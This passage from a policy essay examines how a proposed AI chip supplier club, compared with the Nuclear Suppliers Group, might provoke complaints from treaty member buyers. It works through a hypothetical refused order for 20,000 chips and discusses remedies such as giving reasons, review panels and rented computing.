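Publishing the numbers is much less certain to help. The European Union's published total has settled nothing, though it covers too many kinds of goods to be a fair test. A chip club could run a better test by publishing, for treaty members alone, how many applications it received, how many it refused and how long buyers waited.

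Members that feel cheated will protest and resist new inspection duties well before they leave. A government that leaves the NPT loses its claim to supplies and alarms its suppliers, but it can refuse an extra inspection agreement with few consequences. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties says in its 2025 paper on safeguards that additional measures must not "undermine, condition or in any way negatively affect" members' rights. It also complains that confidential inspection data has leaked, and wants the IAEA to consult a country closely before changing how it inspects there. Data centre owners would have similar worries, since they hold trade secrets and their customers' records.

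This resistance could do more harm to an AI treaty, because the treaty's inspections would almost certainly start weak. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all of the strongest nuclear verification systems had weaker predecessors. He recommends that governments start with an incomplete system for AI, with powers they can extend later. A disappointed buyer could then withhold its agreement to each extension. But this prediction assumes that a country would lose a lot by leaving. It might leave sooner if a rival supplier would sell to it, or if it already had a large stock of new chips.

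Some large power will take up the buyers' cause, as India did in the 1990s and China has done since 2021. This prediction is fairly safe because China already applies the complaint to AI. A riskier prediction is that the large power will ask for less once it has what it wants. India began abstaining after it got its exemption, and China dropped its proposal for a universal framework, though possibly just to win votes. This pattern carries over to AI as long as large powers fight over access to chips.

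Finally, suppliers will offer services before equipment, and some buyers will not accept the services as a substitute. Nuclear suppliers would much rather sell fuel than the plants that make it. At the 2026 Review Conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties urged "caution" even about guaranteed fuel supplies, and insisted that any scheme respect non-discrimination and address every member's concerns. Rented computing power is the closest AI equivalent, and buyers who care about independence as well as price will object to it for the same reason.

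The table below gives a rough probability for each prediction and an observation that would show it to be wrong. The probabilities assume that both the treaty and the club come into being.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Objections grow with the distance between agreed and added conditions | 75% | Members object just as strongly to club rules copied from the treaty |
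| Favouring an outsider costs more goodwill than equal strictness | 75% | Members' votes, statements and ratifications react no more to an exception than to a strict rule for all |
| Secrecy keeps the complaint alive even when refusals are rare | 85% | Members drop the complaint for two review conferences while the club publishes no figures |
| Members resist new inspection duties before they leave | 85% | A member leaves over refused chips without having resisted any new duty |
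| A large power champions the buyers | 95% | No major power demands access to chips at the UN or in treaty talks within five years of the club's founding |
| The champion asks for less once it has access or chips to sell | 60% | It gets either and keeps demanding a club open to all |
| Suppliers offer services before chips, and some buyers call this inadequate | 80% | Nearly all developing members accept rented computing as meeting the promise |

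### An order for 20,000 chips

A developing country in this imagined treaty orders 20,000 advanced AI chips for a national computing centre, to be used for medical research, weather forecasting and a language model for its schools. If each chip costs about $30,000, the order comes to $600 million, which the country can pay. The order is large, but below the limit of about 50,000 chips per country that the United States briefly planned for most countries in 2025. Inspectors have visited every data centre the country has declared and found nothing wrong.

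One supplier refuses the order because it has a confidential report that a trading company in the country resold chips to a buyer under sanctions, and the club's guidelines require buyers to have export controls like the club's own. The other suppliers consult it and refuse too. In the same month, the suppliers approve 20,000 of the same chips for a close ally of the club's leading government. The ally has not joined the treaty, and no international inspector has seen its data centres.

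On substance, the buyer complains that it did everything the treaty required and the suppliers then asked for more. It has a fair case, but the inspections may not have covered what worries the suppliers. Inspectors checked how the country uses the chips in its declared data centres, which reveals little about whether someone will resell the next shipment. That worry is realistic, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

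A flat refusal is still hard to justify if the suppliers could manage the risk of resale another way. For example, they could deliver 2,000 chips at a time and have inspectors count each batch before sending the next. If the suppliers rejected this without giving a reason, the buyer could reasonably suspect that resale was not their real concern.

The buyer doesn't know who refused first, what was in the report or what would change the decision, and has nobody to appeal to. According to one document in the NPT Briefing Book, the Zangger Committee's understandings "have no status in international law" and are arrangements its members made unilaterally. If the chip club takes the same form, it can tell the buyer that it made no decision and that each government applied its own law.

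This complaint is the easiest to answer. The club could promise a written reason for any refusal within 60 days, omitting secret intelligence, and let a panel that includes buyers review the decision. Even without the power to order a sale, the panel could embarrass a supplier whose reasons were poor and tell a buyer with a real smuggling problem what to fix.

The discrimination complaint is the most damaging because it spreads to countries that have never ordered a chip. Every treaty member can see that the ally got its chips without accepting inspections, so they all have reason to wonder what they gained by joining. The suppliers may have a reasonable defence if the ally lets their officials guard the data centre and track each chip, but they would then have to explain why they didn't offer the treaty member the same arrangement. The ally in this example has done less than India, which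 put some of its reactors under international inspection in exchange for its exemption.

The suppliers could remove the discrimination by refusing the ally too, but the buyer would still have no chips. The buyer would gain more if the suppliers offered each country 20,000 chips on the condition that it accept the same inspections and tracking as the other. The ally would then have a reason to join the treaty.

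The suppliers could instead offer the buyer assistance. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) lists several kinds that a similar agreement could provide, including subsidized use of finished AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe thinks the countries receiving help should decide what they want, and he admits that some developing countries feel that programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short.

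For the weather service, reserved capacity abroad might be as good as owning chips. But the medical researchers might not be allowed to send patient records abroad, and the education ministry might worry that a foreign provider could cut off its schools. Assistance also solves a problem this buyer doesn't have, since it could already afford the chips. A poorer member that could never have paid $600 million might gladly accept the same offer, and the suppliers could then cite its thanks when replying to the buyer's complaint.

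### Where chips differ from centrifuges

A buyer of nuclear equipment in this position could do little except protest or look for a supplier willing to stretch the rules. A chip buyer can instead rent computing power, for example, or download a model. These and other differences between the two technologies affect how strongly buyers are likely to object and how much the club can ignore them.

Chips have many more uses than enrichment plants, which O'Keefe considers the most glaring flaw in comparing them with highly enriched uranium. An AI club should therefore draw louder complaints, and from more countries. Most developing countries never wanted an enrichment plant, so the strictest nuclear rules did not affect them, but nearly all of them have some use for advanced computing. The suppliers' security argument is also weaker when almost every likely use is harmless. Suppliers could reduce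 the problem by controlling only the most advanced AI chips. Belfield cites an estimate that these are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, but they are also the chips that a national AI programme most needs.

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods, which strengthens both a supplier club and the objections to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that each dual-use good on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. By contrast, some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. A few governments can therefore agree quickly, and a refused buyer has fewer alternatives. A small club would also have fewer members that sympathize with buyers. A club of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and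 South Korea would have no equivalent of Brazil, which resisted the additional protocol from inside the NSG, so its rules would probably be stricter.

Suppliers can also rent out computing power over the internet, which they cannot do with a reactor. This weakens the complaint about access but strengthens the one about dependence. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of processor used for AI. The United States and China had nearly half of the cloud regions with those processors. Most countries would therefore rent from abroad, often from a company in one of these two rival powers. Suppliers could also control rentals, as O'Keefe suggests they might for large amounts of computing, and customers would then lose their easiest alternative to buying the processors.

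A reactor can run for decades, but Belfield notes that chips can fall behind within a few years or even months, so companies have to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier. Delay therefore does much more harm than it does with reactors, because a buyer that waits a year for a licence may get chips that its competitors are already replacing. Ageing also makes leaving the treaty less attractive, since a country that leaves with a full data centre won't have a competitive one for long. This is mostly an advantage for the club, though with each new generation of chips a new refusal could offend a buyer. Suppliers can also correct a mistake, because a country they wrongly refused this year can catch up by buying the next generation.

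Once a developer releases the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel. Someone with a bomb design still needs the fissile material, whereas downloading a model lets a person skip training, the most expensive step. Released weights therefore weaken the club, but they also soften the complaint against it, because a refused country can adapt a smaller open model on ordinary servers, as Gomes recommends for much of the developing world. This is only a partial substitute, since large models still need advanced chips to run well. If the club responded by restricting the release of weights, it would anger many governments and researchers that had no interest in importing chips.

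A rival supplier may stay outside an AI club. Belfield expected in 2024 that China probably would not join such an agreement, whereas China and Russia both belong to the NSG. O'Keefe worries that Chinese technological aid with fewer conditions would compete with the club's offers, and Sastry and colleagues point out that American controls encourage others to build a supply chain without American parts. Competition from outside the club improves buyers' bargaining position. The suppliers might relax their terms for countries that China is courting, which would help those countries but make the rules less equal. A rival supplier would also make leaving the treaty easier, so the prediction that members protest before they leave is less certain for AI than for nuclear technology.

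The rival's effect depends on what it can sell. Belfield wrote in 2024 that an independent chip industry was years if not decades away, but China has had two more years to work on one. Gomes cites figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and roughly 15 per cent in China. With that share, China can supply some friends generously, but perhaps not everyone the club turns away.

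The most important difference is that no organisation yet inspects data centres the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues explain that some nuclear methods won't work for chips, because chips aren't radioactive and border detectors can't find them. Inspectors counting chips might also see sensitive information. Baker thinks that in the long run, with enough preparation, including ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, the problems would be no worse than those governments have managed in nuclear arms control. His rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs could be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections. But the IAEA took about thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for comprehensive safeguards, and an AI inspection system would need Baker's preparations first.

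Until there are inspectors for AI, suppliers will judge buyers for themselves, which makes the complaint about substance harder to resolve. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties calls comprehensive safeguards the "universal standard" for verification and concludes that any further limits on supply are "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty". An AI buyer couldn't make this argument, because it would have no recognized proof of good behaviour. The suppliers could fairly reply that they have only their own conditions to rely on.

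Because AI has no inspectors, the order of events is also different. The IAEA and the NPT came before the NSG, so most buyers had already joined the treaty or were deciding whether to join before they learned all the suppliers' terms. With AI, the export controls came first. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would already know how the suppliers behave and could demand that the text limit the suppliers' conditions. Unhappy countries could also refuse to join, which is easier than leaving.

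This gives AI suppliers a stronger reason to listen than nuclear suppliers had. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats sharing AI resources as an incentive for countries that are not at the forefront of the technology. The incentive won't work if those countries expect the club to take back what the treaty offers. Hatz describes an earlier warning, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one study in her review concludes that it did so because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead.

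### Whether designers can afford to ignore the complaint

A sceptic could accept most of these predictions and still argue that they don't matter much. Despite fifty years of complaints, the suppliers added conditions and kept control of their rules. No country left the treaty over Article IV, and the last three Review Conferences failed over other disputes. Most states with comprehensive safeguards even accepted the additional protocol. If a supplier club for AI provoked only similar objections, a government worried about dangerous AI might gladly put up with them.

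The sceptic can add that concessions also have drawbacks. Chips can be shipped while a panel of buyers reviews a refusal, and smugglers can learn from published reasons what to avoid next time. If advanced AI is as dangerous as supporters of a treaty believe, they might accept a bad reputation for the club in order to keep it fast.

This is a strong argument about whether a club can survive. It bears less on how well the club's treaty works, and there the nuclear suppliers probably did lose something. At the end of 2024, forty states had comprehensive safeguards but no additional protocol in force. Baker found that inspections under comprehensive safeguards alone repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities, especially before the 1990s. With the additional protocol, the system has had no known major failure. He cautions that this record is limited because the system has faced at most a few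 known attempts at serious cheating.

It is hard to say how much of the missing inspection is due to the complaint. The best-known refusals, by Egypt and Brazil, have other explanations, and many of the other states have little nuclear activity to inspect. If the suppliers had dropped every disputed condition, perhaps only a few of the forty would have signed. Those few might still matter, because a single missed plant can be enough for a weapons programme.

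Resentment also reduced cooperation among the suppliers themselves. France opposed further NSG meetings during the years when Pakistan was buying enrichment equipment, and cited this resentment as one of its reasons.

The loss of goodwill is real but even harder to measure. Inter Press Service (2026) reports that at the end of the 2026 Review Conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said it was "simply wrong" for the nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation duties whatever the five did about disarmament. She was talking about Article VI, and many governments care more about that broken promise than about export licences. But a government that feels cheated on disarmament will also be less patient about a refused sale.

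On balance, the sceptic is right that the complaint won't stop a chip club from working, but designers still shouldn't discount it. The nuclear suppliers could tolerate resentment because most countries had already joined the treaty and accepted inspections. AI suppliers would have to persuade countries to join a treaty, and then to accept stronger inspections every few years as the technology changed, all while turning down orders from some of the same governments.

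A club could also adopt several of the remedies and still refuse a dangerous sale. It could give reasons, set itself deadlines, publish its refusals and offer an outsider nothing that it wouldn't offer a treaty member. It would mostly give up the freedom to favour its friends, which the leading supplier may value more than the others do.

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by checking whether countries that suppliers refused were slower to accept the additional protocol than similar countries that got what they ordered. But the NSG's members keep those refusals confidential.
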